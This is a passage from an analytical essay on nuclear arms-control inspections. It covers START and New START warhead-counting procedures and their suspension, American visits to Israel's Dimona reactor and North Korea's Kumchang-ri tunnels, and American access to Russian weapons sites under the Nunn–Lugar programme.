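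By then Dolzikova thought it more likely that Russia had no intention of complying and would obstruct any inspection. She still favoured offering a mutual one, since a refusal would at least be visible. Podvig thought a visit could work only if the two governments agreed beforehand that Russia would show the missile and the United States would declare itself satisfied. That would in effect have meant withdrawing the American accusation, and he did not expect Washington to do so. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

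## Strategic arms inspections and their suspension, 1994 to 2026

The long-range missiles and bombers of the United States and Russia, which the INF Treaty did not cover, came under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) from 1994 to 2009 and New START from 2011 to 2026. Both treaties gave the two governments the same inspection rights, so the record is a fair test of whether equal rights keep inspections going. Inspections continued for about 25 years, apart from a gap between the treaties, then stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

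START I allowed each side 28 short-notice inspections a year. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, New START reduced this to ten "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight "Type Two" inspections, for non-deployed weapons. The cut was smaller than it looks, because Russia had fewer sites by then and a single Type One visit covered what had taken two inspections under START I.

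The State Department counted 328 New START inspections by the United States and Russia before inspections stopped in March 2020. Each country was allowed 18 a year, or 324 between them over nine full treaty years, so both were using almost their whole quota. They continued to do so after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and after the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019.

### Counting warheads without seeing them

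START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many it carried. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that for missiles this meant the actual number on board. Satellite images can show silos but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so inspectors had to check on site.

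The host received at least 32 hours' notice of a warhead count, but the notice did not name the base. The United States and Russia's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* gave the inspectors four hours after landing to name it, and the host then had one hour to restrict movement and work there. Missiles could not leave, and neither could closed vehicles or covered objects big enough to hold one. Silo doors had to stay shut, submarines had to stay in port, and nobody could start fitting or removing warheads.

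At the base, the escorts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors then picked one missile. The host therefore had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose.

If the missile was in a silo, the inspectors first checked that they were at the right one. They used satellite receivers supplied by the host, which they had tested and sealed on arrival in the country. The reading had to match the silo's declared position to within 12 seconds of arc, or about 370 metres from north to south. They then stood within 50 metres of the silo, where possible, and watched the door open.

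The host's technicians could prepare the missile's front section, which carries the warheads, out of the inspectors' sight. To make sure nobody removed a warhead in the meantime, the inspectors could search the room or vehicle beforehand and watch or seal every exit. If the technicians had taken the front section off inside the silo, each inspector could look at the top of the missile for up to three minutes to confirm that the whole section had been removed.

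Before the count, the host could cover each reentry vehicle, the cone that protects a warhead as it reenters the atmosphere. The cover could be hard, soft or a mixture, as long as inspectors could still count the reentry vehicles. They could measure a hard cover before it went on, but could only look at the general shape of a soft one. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the covered front section from no more than five metres away. Afterwards, they could search the room again for anything the host had taken off. This is close to the purest form of managed access, since inspectors learned the number of reentry vehicles and very little else.

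Front sections can also carry objects that are not warheads, such as decoys. If the host declared an object non-nuclear, it could show this with a neutron detector, because nuclear warheads give off neutrons. The escorts averaged two background readings and added four times the square root of the average to set a threshold. With a background of 100 counts, the threshold was 140. The object was accepted as non-nuclear if the average of two readings beside it was no higher than the threshold. Neutron counts fluctuate at random, but a non-nuclear object would exceed the threshold only a few times in 100,000 tests.

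The inspectors recorded the results in a written report. If something looked wrong, they could ask for a photograph, which an escort took with the host's camera after both sides had agreed on the angle. The report could include both sides' accounts of any complaint about conduct that they could not settle on the spot.

Ten counts a year covered at most ten missiles out of several hundred. Edward Warner, the Defense Secretary's representative at the negotiations, told the Senate this was enough to deter cheating, because each side would know the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reports his testimony.

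### A cover that hid too much

In 2005 the State Department complained that the covers Russia placed over warheads, and the way it fitted them, had in some cases kept START I inspectors from confirming the number of warheads underneath. One of the missiles concerned was the SS-25, which was supposed to carry a single warhead. Inspectors can confirm that there is only one warhead if the cover fits closely, but a loose cover might hide two or three.

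In February 2006, Russia demonstrated the warhead cover to American inspectors at the Vypolzovo missile base, northwest of Moscow, because showing the bare warhead would have revealed its design. The inspectors measured the cover's outer rings at 134 and 132 centimetres across, its narrowest inner ring at 87 centimetres and its length at 229 centimetres. The inner ring presumably mattered most, because it limited what could fit through the cover's frame.

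The two governments then needed a way to show that the cover at each later inspection was the same one, fitted in the same way. They agreed on a procedure in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the body that START I had set up for such disputes. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) records it. Russian escorts would thread a cable through the rear part of the frame so that nobody could take the frame apart, and the inspectors would seal the cable's ends. The inspectors would measure the cover twice, and the averages had to be within five per cent of the 2006 figures. A second sealed cord would hang from under the cover during the 15-minute viewing, to show that nobody had swapped the frame. At the end, the inspectors would check all the seals.

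If everything matched, the inspectors put an asterisk in their report in place of the usual yes-or-no answer about extra warheads, and added a note that the number had been "indirectly confirmed". The United States gave up a direct count, and Russia gave up some freedom in how it covered its missile. The agreement came fifteen months after the demonstration and included a trial period in which the United States could still object.

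Equal rights seem to have contributed little to this settlement. The extra steps applied only to Russian SS-25s, and there is no sign that the Americans covered up their own missiles in retaliation. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes an even more generous settlement from the same period. START I banned adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new missile, the RS-24. A new type was supposed to look different from the old one, but the RS-24 did not. The commission agreed that Russia would mark the launcher with paint and attach a red box to the missile's canister.

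The problem was serious because the RS-24 let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have deployed. Both governments wanted the treaty to work, and they were able to get round the problem with red paint. Podvig and Woolf conclude that Washington apparently made a political decision not to treat the matter as a violation.

### Flights, visas and the pandemic

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. In early 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, to February 2026, while inspections were still suspended. Inspections could have resumed after a long interruption, as they had before. Neither government had a right to send inspectors between the end of START I in December 2009 and the start of New START in February 2011, but the visits then resumed without much trouble.

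By the summer of 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine, the United States and its allies had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, and Washington was pressing to restart inspections. On 8 August, Russia notified the United States that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection. It relied on a clause in the treaty's protocol, quoted in DFNC's *Temporary Measures*, that allowed exemptions "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty". That clause seems a poor basis for closing every base at once with no end date, though Moscow promised to lift the exemption once the two sides had solved the underlying problems.

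Those problems were mainly about travel, according to Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022). Normal flights between Russia and the United States had stopped, American allies had closed their airspace to planes carrying Russian inspectors, and countries on the way had tightened their visa rules. The ministry argued that American inspectors faced no such obstacles, which gave the United States "unilateral advantages" and in practice deprived Russia of its right to inspect. It also cited the pandemic, with more than 120,000 new cases a day in the United States. It did not cite the war, as DW's *New START* noted at the time.

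Russia's complaint about travel had some substance. The United States and Russia had each promised to approve the flight plans of the other's inspection aircraft so that teams would arrive on time. But a plane from Moscow to Washington has to cross other countries' airspace, and Germany and Canada had made no such promise. The INF negotiators had dealt with a similar problem by getting written consent from the countries where the missiles were based. In its statement, however, Russia did not name any inspection that closed airspace or a missing visa had prevented.

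The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* reports that State Department spokesman Ned Price responded on 16 August. The United States held that the sanctions were compatible with the treaty and did not stop Russian inspectors from coming. It also made the return of inspectors the first step towards any talks on a successor treaty.

New START's commission was the place to resolve problems with flights and visas, if those were the real obstacle to inspections. The United States and Russia scheduled a commission meeting in Cairo for the end of November 2022, but Russia called it off shortly before it was due to start.

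### Suspension and countermeasures

On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and meetings. On 21 February, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. Russia would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, but it would no longer admit inspectors or supply the data the treaty required.

Putin said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its NATO allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. He also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones. These objections had little to do with airspace. They reflect the worry central to Coe and Vaynman's model, that an inspecting state will use what it learns against the host. The military risk was probably small, since bombers stand in the open and American satellites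 could already see them. But it must have been hard to explain to Russian officers why they should let Americans inspect a base that Ukraine had just hit.

The United States called Russia's suspension of the New START treaty legally invalid. It described its response as countermeasures, otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take to bring another back into compliance. In March 2023 it withheld the twice-yearly update on its forces. From 1 June it also stopped notifying Russia of the movements and status of individual missiles and launchers, and stopped sharing telemetry, the flight data from missile tests. It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew and cancelled the standing clearance for their aircraft. Like Russia, it said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

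Whether or not Russia's complaint in August 2022 was accurate, Russian inspectors could not enter the United States after June 2023. But the two governments used reciprocity in different ways. In 2022 Russia made it a condition of access, saying American inspectors could return once Russian inspectors could travel on equal terms. That gave Washington something specific to fix. In 2023 the United States used reciprocity as a reason to withdraw access, and the only remedy was for Russia to reverse its decision on the whole treaty. Putin's argument in February 2023 was different again, because equal visits would not have answered it.

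Supporters of equal rights expect a host to comply for fear of losing its own inspections. In 2023 that threat had little force because Russia had not inspected an American base for three years, so revoking its inspectors' visas took away access it was not using. The threat might have had more effect if both sides had still been conducting inspections, as they were when Russia annexed Crimea. Russia had also complained for years, without resolution, that it could not confirm that the United States had properly converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52 bombers that no longer counted under the treaty.

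The inspection rights do not appear to have been the problem, since they were equal, detailed and in full use until the pandemic. The practical means of using them did become unequal, and the United States could probably have done more about that, but the two governments had solved harder problems over the SS-25 cover and the RS-24. By 2022, Russia no longer wanted a solution enough to attend the talks in Cairo.

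In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty limiting missile defences did not allow it. That treaty gave the Americans no right of inspection. The Soviets invited three members of Congress to visit in 1987, but the visit did not settle the matter. In 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without receiving any equal right of inspection. Podvig and Woolf attribute his decision largely to his wish for further arms reductions, since American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate might not approve START otherwise.

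The wider relationship therefore best explains the breakdown. Equal inspection rights may still have helped inspections survive from 2014 to 2020, when relations were already bad, but this is hard to judge because there was no one-sided version of New START for comparison.

### After the treaty expired

The loss of inspections soon made the limits harder to check. In a January 2025 report, the State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024, and that Russia might have gone slightly over it for part of the year. On-site inspections would have allowed the Americans to choose a missile and count its warheads.

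New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but this would not have restored inspections. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), Donald Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), the American under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, says that extending the treaty would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible.

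That week in Abu Dhabi, Russian and American negotiators agreed that new talks should begin quickly. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported, citing a source, that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no date and announced no arms control talks.

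China has consistently refused three-way negotiations on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. It has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each. Equal inspection quotas would probably also expose a larger share of China's forces than of theirs.

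## American visits to suspected nuclear sites in Israel and North Korea

Under the missile treaties, Moscow accepted American inspections in return for the right to inspect sites in the United States. Israel in the 1960s and North Korea in 1999 each let American officials into a suspected nuclear site without gaining any such right, and no treaty obliged them to. Israel, a friend of the United States, gave way to a threat, and North Korea, an adversary, received food. In both cases the Americans reported finding no weapons work, which was badly wrong in Israel's case.

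### Kennedy's demand to see Dimona

In late 1960 the United States discovered that Israel was building a nuclear reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help. Israel described Dimona as a research centre. A reactor that runs on uranium also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, but only after a separate chemical plant has extracted it from the used fuel. It was therefore important to know whether Dimona had such a plant or would get one.

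American scientists first saw Israel's Dimona site in May 1961. A second team got 45 minutes there in September 1962. *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, by the historians Cohen and Burr, calls both tours stage-managed. When the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, complained about the short second visit, Foreign Minister Golda Meir replied that the Americans had chosen to leave so soon.

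In April 1963 President Kennedy asked for full access twice a year. The interval was based on how often a reactor would need refuelling, according to declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive (2019). State Department scientists estimated that a research reactor would need fresh fuel about every two years, but a reactor making plutonium for bombs would need it about every six months, because the longer uranium stays in a reactor, the less suitable its plutonium becomes for weapons. With only one visit a year, inspectors could miss an entire load of fuel being put in and taken out.

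Kennedy had no legal right to have Dimona inspected. The National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* calls his demand for inspections unprecedented, because the United States had not helped to build Dimona and Israel had broken no agreement. Shimon Peres, who ran the nuclear programme as deputy defence minister, thought a sovereign state need not admit inspectors from a country that had played no part in the project.

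David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, neither refused nor agreed. He wrote Kennedy long letters about the Arab threat and asked for a security guarantee, which Kennedy would not trade for access. Ben-Gurion also asked whether the Americans meant to visit Egyptian sites twice a year, and Barbour told him there was nothing to see there. His successor, Levi Eshkol, asked the same about India. Both men had in mind equality with other countries that might build a bomb. Neither seems to have asked to inspect anything in the United States, which would have been of little use to Israel.

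By June, Kennedy was warning in a letter to Ben-Gurion that the American commitment to Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if he could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned before Barbour could deliver the letter, so Kennedy sent almost the same text to Eshkol in early July. Eshkol took nearly seven weeks to answer. He accepted visits in principle but did not commit himself to two a year. George Ball, the under secretary of state, noticed this and in effect suggested replying as if Eshkol had agreed to two. Kennedy's reply did not mention the difference, and American officials later wrote of "agreed" six-monthly visits. Israel had never consented to that schedule, and the visits never took place every six months.

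### Guests on a Saturday

Eshkol had promised a visit before the reactor started up, because some parts of a reactor become inaccessible once it is running. When the team arrived on 18 January 1964, the Israelis said the reactor had started on 26 December 1963. The Israeli atomic energy commission's Hebrew website now lists the start date as July 1963. The team spent 11 hours at Dimona and saw the room intended for a small plutonium plant, which Ben-Gurion had mentioned to Kennedy in 1961. The Israelis said they had postponed the plant. The Americans found no sign of weapons work, but they recommended that future teams visit on two separate days, one week apart, and warned that even this would not prove the site was peaceful.

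That autumn, Eshkol asked to delay the next visit until after the election of November 1965. American analysts calculated that two years without a visit would give Israel time to build a separation plant and make 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. Eshkol then accepted a date in January 1965. The State Department also asked for rules that included two days on site, access to operating records, independent measurements and a check on any plutonium. Eshkol rejected these rules as an intrusion on Israeli sovereignty and said the Americans must come as "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'", and Washington did not object (Cohen and Burr, 2021, *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses*).

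The team's report on the 1965 visit, which Brown (1965) forwarded to Congress for the Atomic Energy Commission, shows how little control the visitors had. They asked to begin on Friday afternoon, but their escort expected difficulty because too many people would still be at work. The Israelis later explained that a Friday visit would mean telling many more people its purpose, so the team went on Saturday, the Jewish sabbath. The visits of 1964, 1966 and 1967 were also on Saturdays.

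At the Dimona gate, an Israeli official had the cameras of two American team members locked in the car. The printed schedule left out two of the uranium plants and allowed ninety minutes for lunch. The Americans got both plants added and lunch cut to half an hour, but they had to break off several conversations, sometimes rudely, because their hosts did not want them there in the evening. They never saw the workshops. When they asked about uranium bought abroad, the Israelis said the question was outside the scope of the visit. After ten and a half hours, the team still agreed that it had a satisfactory basis for its findings. It reported that Dimona had no facilities for separating plutonium and that a weapons programme there was not a near-term possibility.

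The next team was more successful. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966), the team saw almost every building, chose some at random and accounted for about 41 tonnes of uranium from records and a partial count. It could learn nothing about another 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate that Israel had bought from Argentina. This mattered because the records showed the reactor running at less than 8 per cent of its capacity over the previous year, so Israel could have put undeclared uranium through it between visits. The team considered deliberate deception possible but unlikely.

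In April 1967 the American team asked to take smears, which meant wiping surfaces and testing the wipes for radioactive traces. Amos de-Shalit, the physicist who represented the prime minister, consulted somebody and refused. According to the *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967), he said the original agreement ruled out instruments, photographs and sampling. The team also asked whether the French firm Saint-Gobain was designing a separation plant for Israel, and its hosts said it was not.

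### The plant they did not find

Saint-Gobain had in fact supplied a plutonium plant. Cohen and Burr describe a six-storey underground facility at Dimona, which Israel completed around 1965 and which probably began producing plutonium late that year or in 1966. In September 1963, during construction, Eshkol told senior ministers that he feared the visiting Americans would discover it, but no team ever did.

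Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* recounts that about a month after the 1967 visit, on the eve of the Six-Day War, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices with plutonium from Dimona. The visiting team had estimated that the reactor and its storage pool held about 11 kilograms of plutonium, all of it still inside the fuel. Some other fuel must therefore have passed through the reactor and the hidden plant without the Americans seeing it.

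Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. The American journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1991 that the visitors saw a fake control room with misleading readings. He relied on anonymous Israeli sources, so this is less certain than the existence of the plant, which the Israeli whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu revealed in 1986 and French sources confirmed.

The visiting scientists also looked for signs that Israel had changed its plans and decided to build a separation plant, although the plant had been part of the project from the beginning. They did so because Washington assumed by 1964 that Israel would need to take a new political decision before building one. An American intelligence committee had reported in December 1960 that the project included a separation plant, but for some reason later estimates omitted this finding.

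How much a clean report should have reassured American officials depended on how likely the inspectors were to find a hidden plant. To use invented numbers, suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that Dimona has a hidden plant, and that a team would find such a plant one time in five. A clean report should lower his estimate only from 50 to 44 per cent. If the team would find the plant four times in five, the estimate should fall to 17 per cent. Repeating the visit under the same rules adds little, because whatever hid the plant from the first team will probably hide it from the next.

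Reports of finding nothing suspicious also went out of date quickly. One of the 1966 visitors thought Israel could install a small separation plant within 12 to 18 months without any new construction visible from outside. In March 1967 embassy sources in Tel Aviv alleged that Israel had such a plant at Dimona or was about to finish one. Thomas Hughes, the head of State Department intelligence, wrote in the memo *Nuclear Developments* that he could neither prove nor disprove this. He considered the observations of April 1966 already out of date and said only another inspection could settle the matter. Six weeks later the next team went to Dimona and stated flatly that no plant existed or was under construction, but the embassy's sources had been right about the plant.

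Some American officials had expected the visits to provide weak evidence. Algie Wells of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote in 1963 that, without proper accounting for nuclear material, the visits could not rule out that Israel was using it for military purposes. JTA's *U.S. Experts Find Israel Reactor Is Not Producing Atomic Weapons* also told newspaper readers that the 1966 findings were only tentative because a single inspection a year was inconclusive.

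### What Washington would risk over Dimona

Kennedy's threat got Americans into the Israeli site but gave them limited access once inside. The State Department's 1964 rules for visits resembled the later standard for international inspections, and Cohen and Burr think that if the United States had fought hard for them, it might have had a chance of seeing through the concealment. The United States had considerable leverage over Israel, but to use it, President Johnson would have had to risk relations with a friendly country over a suspicion that his own experts repeatedly told him was unfounded.

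By allowing the visits, Israel mainly kept the American support that Kennedy had threatened to reduce. It gained no inspection rights or security guarantee in return. In May 1963, American diplomats argued in instructions reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library that the earlier visits had helped Israel by giving it quiet international support. Even so, Israel closely resembled the hypothetical host that accepts inspectors only to avoid a heavy penalty.

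The threat faded in 1969. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted President Nixon to press Israel over its nuclear programme, and the United States had not yet delivered the Phantom jets Israel had ordered. Ynetnews reports that officials decided not to tie the aircraft openly to the nuclear issue at their first meeting with the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. Nixon opposed pressure altogether. According to the National Security Archive, he would tolerate Israeli nuclear weapons as long as they stayed secret.

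The last team went to Dimona that July. In August its frustrated members said the American government was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort". The National Security Archive's *Americans Visit Dimona* says they were right. Nixon and Golda Meir, by then prime minister, reached an understanding in September, and the visits ended.

A case can still be made for the American visits in Israel. Having to hide a plant constrains the host, and the fear of discovery that Eshkol described to his ministers was real. The 1965 team found the fuel factory on standby and the research programme short of money. Cohen and Burr accept that the slowdown was real, but they say it was meant to support the cover story. The declassified papers contain no evidence that the visits delayed the underground plant or the first devices, and the National Security Archive judges that the inspections had little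 deterrent effect.

A better argument for the visits is that they may have lowered the risk of war by falsely reassuring Egypt about the Dimona reactor. President Nasser had talked of attacking it, and in July 1963 the American ambassador in Cairo said that past assurances about the reactor had helped to calm the situation. But Ben-Gurion and Eshkol both preferred to keep Nasser uncertain, and Eshkol asked the United States not to tell him about the visits. It agreed for the time being.

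The visits may have left Washington less well informed about Israel's nuclear program. In early 1963, before they became regular, the White House adviser Robert Komer told Kennedy that Israel might have a very limited nuclear capability by 1967 or 1968, which proved almost exactly right. The reports from the visits over the next four years gave Washington reasons to doubt his forecast.

### A look inside Kumchang-ri

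By the time the question of access arose, North Korea had frozen its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon under the Agreed Framework, which it signed with the United States in October 1994. In return, it was to receive two modern power reactors and, until the first was ready, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. International inspectors monitored the freeze, but the United States had no right to send its own officials to other suspected sites.

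In August 1998 the American press reported that intelligence agencies had found a huge underground complex under construction at Kumchang-ri, in the hills northwest of Yongbyon. The agencies suspected it would hold a new reactor or plutonium plant, either of which would have broken the 1994 agreement. Two weeks later North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan. In October, Congress made part of the fuel oil money depend on an agreement about the underground site.

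Charles Kartman, the American envoy, went to Pyongyang in November to ask for access. North Korea denied that the site was nuclear and demanded $300 million for a visit. The United States refused to pay for an inspection. After four months of talks, the two governments announced a settlement in New York on 16 March 1999. North Korea would give the Americans "satisfactory access", with a first visit in May and later visits to address concerns about the site's future use. The United States would take a step to improve political and economic relations.

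That step was a project to help North Korea grow potatoes, which American charities were to help run. It came with 1,000 tonnes of seed potatoes and 100,000 tonnes of food. The United States also pledged several hundred thousand tonnes of food that spring through the UN's World Food Programme.

American officials insisted that neither the food aid nor the potato project was payment for access. North Korea had been suffering from famine since the mid-1990s, the United States had been sending food for several years, and the UN was appealing for more. Republican critics in Congress replied that the administration was rewarding North Korea for letting Americans check a promise it had already made. The amounts support the critics' view. American food aid rose from about 200,000 tonnes in 1998 to nearly 700,000 in 1999, then fell to under 300,000 in 2000. Hunger alone is unlikely to explain the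 1999 increase, though some of the food would surely have gone to North Korea anyway. The potato project is harder to separate from the access, since the two governments announced the access and the promise of better relations in the same statement.

By calling the aid humanitarian, the United States avoided setting a cash price for entry that North Korea could have demanded the next time someone photographed a suspicious tunnel. The objection to paying for access to suspected sites is that it might encourage a poor government to dig more of them. There is no sign that North Korea dug Kumchang-ri for this purpose, but it received a good deal of food around the time it showed the Americans the empty tunnel there. American payments at Russian weapons sites, by contrast, went towards work that both governments wanted done.

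A State Department team spent several days at Kumchang-ri in late May 1999. It measured the underground areas and made video recordings, which was much more than Israel had allowed at Dimona. It found a large network of unfinished, empty tunnels. In June the department announced that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction. The tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor of the Yongbyon type and poorly suited to a plutonium plant. The department could not rule out that North Korea had intended some other nuclear use, and thought the site could house a plutonium plant with substantial changes. A second team visited in May 2000 and found the tunnels still empty and essentially unchanged.

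North Korea could have removed equipment in the nine months between the first press reports and the first visit, but it could not easily have reduced the size of a chamber cut for a reactor. The finding therefore rested mostly on the dimensions of the excavation, which are difficult to fake, whereas at Dimona the teams had relied on operating records, conversations and the rooms their hosts showed them. The second visit dealt with the ageing problem that Hughes had described, at least for a year. Neither visit established why North Korea had dug the tunnels.

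Israel and North Korea both insisted on the word "visit". Israel used it to keep out instruments, while North Korea allowed measurements, probably because Israel had a plant to hide and North Korea had only an empty tunnel. Israel's refusal to allow smear samples in 1967 would have been a good sign that it was hiding something. The same inference would have been unreliable in Iraq, which kept obstructing inspectors after its weapons programmes had ended.

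If North Korea had refused access, the United States could have stopped the fuel oil and the work on the reactors. North Korea could then have restarted Yongbyon, where about 8,000 used fuel rods held enough plutonium for several bombs. Both governments had a lot to lose, unlike in the dispute over Dimona after Johnson and Nixon stopped threatening Israel. The risk of a restart also gave Washington a reason to provide food rather than confront North Korea, even if officials disliked how that looked.

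The defence of limited visits is much stronger in the North Korean case. A mistaken suspicion had endangered the 1994 agreement, and the team removed most of that suspicion within a few days. The freeze at Yongbyon lasted until the end of 2002. In September 1999 North Korea agreed to suspend long-range missile tests while talks continued, and the United States announced that it would ease sanctions. The visit alone did not bring this about, but talks would have been very difficult while Congress believed that North Korea was building a secret reactor.

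The visits could not establish anything about other sites. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, which can provide material for a bomb without a reactor or a plutonium plant. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the international inspectors at Yongbyon, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

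## American access to Russian weapons sites in exchange for money

American officials paid openly for work at Russian weapons sites and had a written right to check how the money was used. They never admitted that their food aid to North Korea was payment for a visit.

The Soviet Union had about 30,000 nuclear weapons when it collapsed in 1991. That autumn Congress, led by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, let the president spend up to $400 million of the defence budget on helping the successor states secure and destroy their weapons. This became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn–Lugar, which paid for cutting up missiles, bombers and submarines and supplied railcars and containers for moving nuclear weapons safely.

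In Russia the programme was based on the *Agreement on SSD Program* (1992), which George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin concluded that June (SSD stood for "safe and secure dismantlement"). Article XIII gave American officials the right to examine how Russia used the aid, "if possible" where the aid was located, and to inspect the records. Russia gained no right to inspect anything in the United States. The American right was also narrower than a treaty inspection because it covered only the aid, so officials could ask to see a crane that the United States had bought but had no general right to look at the missiles beside it.

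A history of the agreement by Russia Matters (2017) describes Russia as admitting its former enemies to its most sensitive facilities. Americans did enter secret cities that no foreigner had been allowed to visit, but Russia used the words "if possible" to keep them out of other places.

### Checking the equipment

The General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, studied these checks in *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001). The Americans had to give 30 days' notice of a formal visit, called an "audit and examination", and could make no more than three a year for each project. The 1992 agreement gave them a general right to carry out examinations, but they also needed a separate agreement on how to examine individual projects. Host governments also had to approve nearly every visit in advance.

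The visits were mostly stocktaking. At a business centre in Reutov, near Moscow, GAO's staff watched a team check about $270,000 worth of office equipment. In Ukraine, a project manager saw 16 of 33 American dump trucks at a missile elimination site in October 2000 and accounted for the rest from records. Two months later, an examination team saw 17 at the same site.

The Pentagon planned 23 examinations across the former Soviet Union in 2000 but carried out 14, mainly because of a dispute with Russia over the rules. Seven of the 13 planned for Russia did not take place. Since 1999 Russia had refused to admit examination teams to sites where American equipment helped to destroy long-range missiles, bombers and submarines, or to store nuclear material safely. The Pentagon considered the refusal a breach of Russia's obligations.

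Yet Russia usually let American project managers into the same sites, probably because the managers controlled the payments. By 2000 nearly all the new aid consisted of services, such as dismantling a submarine, under fixed-price contracts. The contractor received its money only after an American representative had accepted each stage of the work. An examination team, by contrast, came to count equipment that Russia already had. The company that maintained the equipment was also welcome. Of the 361 visits it scheduled between May 2000 and April 2001, only nine were turned down, all at Russian sites for eliminating strategic weapons.

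Russia would not let Americans into its warhead stores but agreed to photograph the equipment there. An American team explained what it wanted to see and supplied the cameras, the film and an identifying mark that had to appear in every picture. Russian officials took the photographs at the site and brought them to the team, which compared them with its inventory. In January 2001 the Pentagon accepted such a picture as proof that a large container for transporting warheads was at one of the stores. Russia could also send railcars elsewhere for inspection.

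A dated photograph can show that a fire engine was at a warhead store on a given day, but not what happened to it afterwards. GAO was fairly unconcerned about this, because less than 5 per cent of the aid by value was in places closed to Americans. That share looks small partly because most of the aid was services rather than equipment. Five per cent of the $2.5 billion that the Pentagon had committed would be $125 million, or more than a third of the value of all the equipment it had supplied. The closed stores also held the warheads, whose theft was one of the main fears behind the programme.

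Even full access to the equipment could not ensure that the aid achieved its purpose. According to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), two failed projects in Russia cost the programme almost $200 million. One of them, a plant for disposing of liquid rocket fuel, never operated because Russia had used the fuel for space launches. Inspectors could have checked the whole plant without learning whether Russia would supply the fuel.

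### The plutonium store at Mayak

The most expensive dispute over access concerned Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals. After 1991, Russian officials said that a shortage of secure storage might slow the dismantling of warheads. American agencies could not confirm the shortage, but the Pentagon agreed in 1992 to help design a storage facility and in 1993 to help build it.

In 1996 the Pentagon capped its contribution at half the cost of the storage facility, or about $275 million. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999) reports that Russia provided less than 14 per cent of the funding planned through 1999 and said in April 1998 that it could contribute little more. The two governments then settled on one building instead of two and raised the American limit to $413 million. The building would have room for 25,000 containers, whose contents would include 50 tonnes of plutonium.

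The United States wanted to know whether the material was secure, whether Russia might put it back into weapons, and whether it had come from weapons. Its origin mattered because the storage facility was supposed to help Russia dismantle warheads. If Russia filled the facility with plutonium that had never been in a warhead, the United States would have paid for safer storage, but Russia's arsenal would have stayed the same size.

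Russian negotiators agreed to measurements showing that the plutonium was weapons-grade, and offered written pledges that it came from weapons. They would not let the Americans measure the shape of the components. Russia planned to reshape every component before sending it to Mayak. According to Hafemeister, in *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*, each container was to hold two plutonium balls of two kilograms each. Russia also kept the exact ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 secret, and intended to mix batches before anyone measured them.

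Russia told the Americans that it was reshaping the plutonium to protect its secrets from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members include more than a hundred states without nuclear weapons. The Americans asked to take their measurements earlier, at the plant where it would be reshaped. Russia refused, partly because of what the Americans would learn there and partly because the United States was not paying for anything at that plant. The second reason was fair if payment was what gave the Americans a right to enter Mayak.

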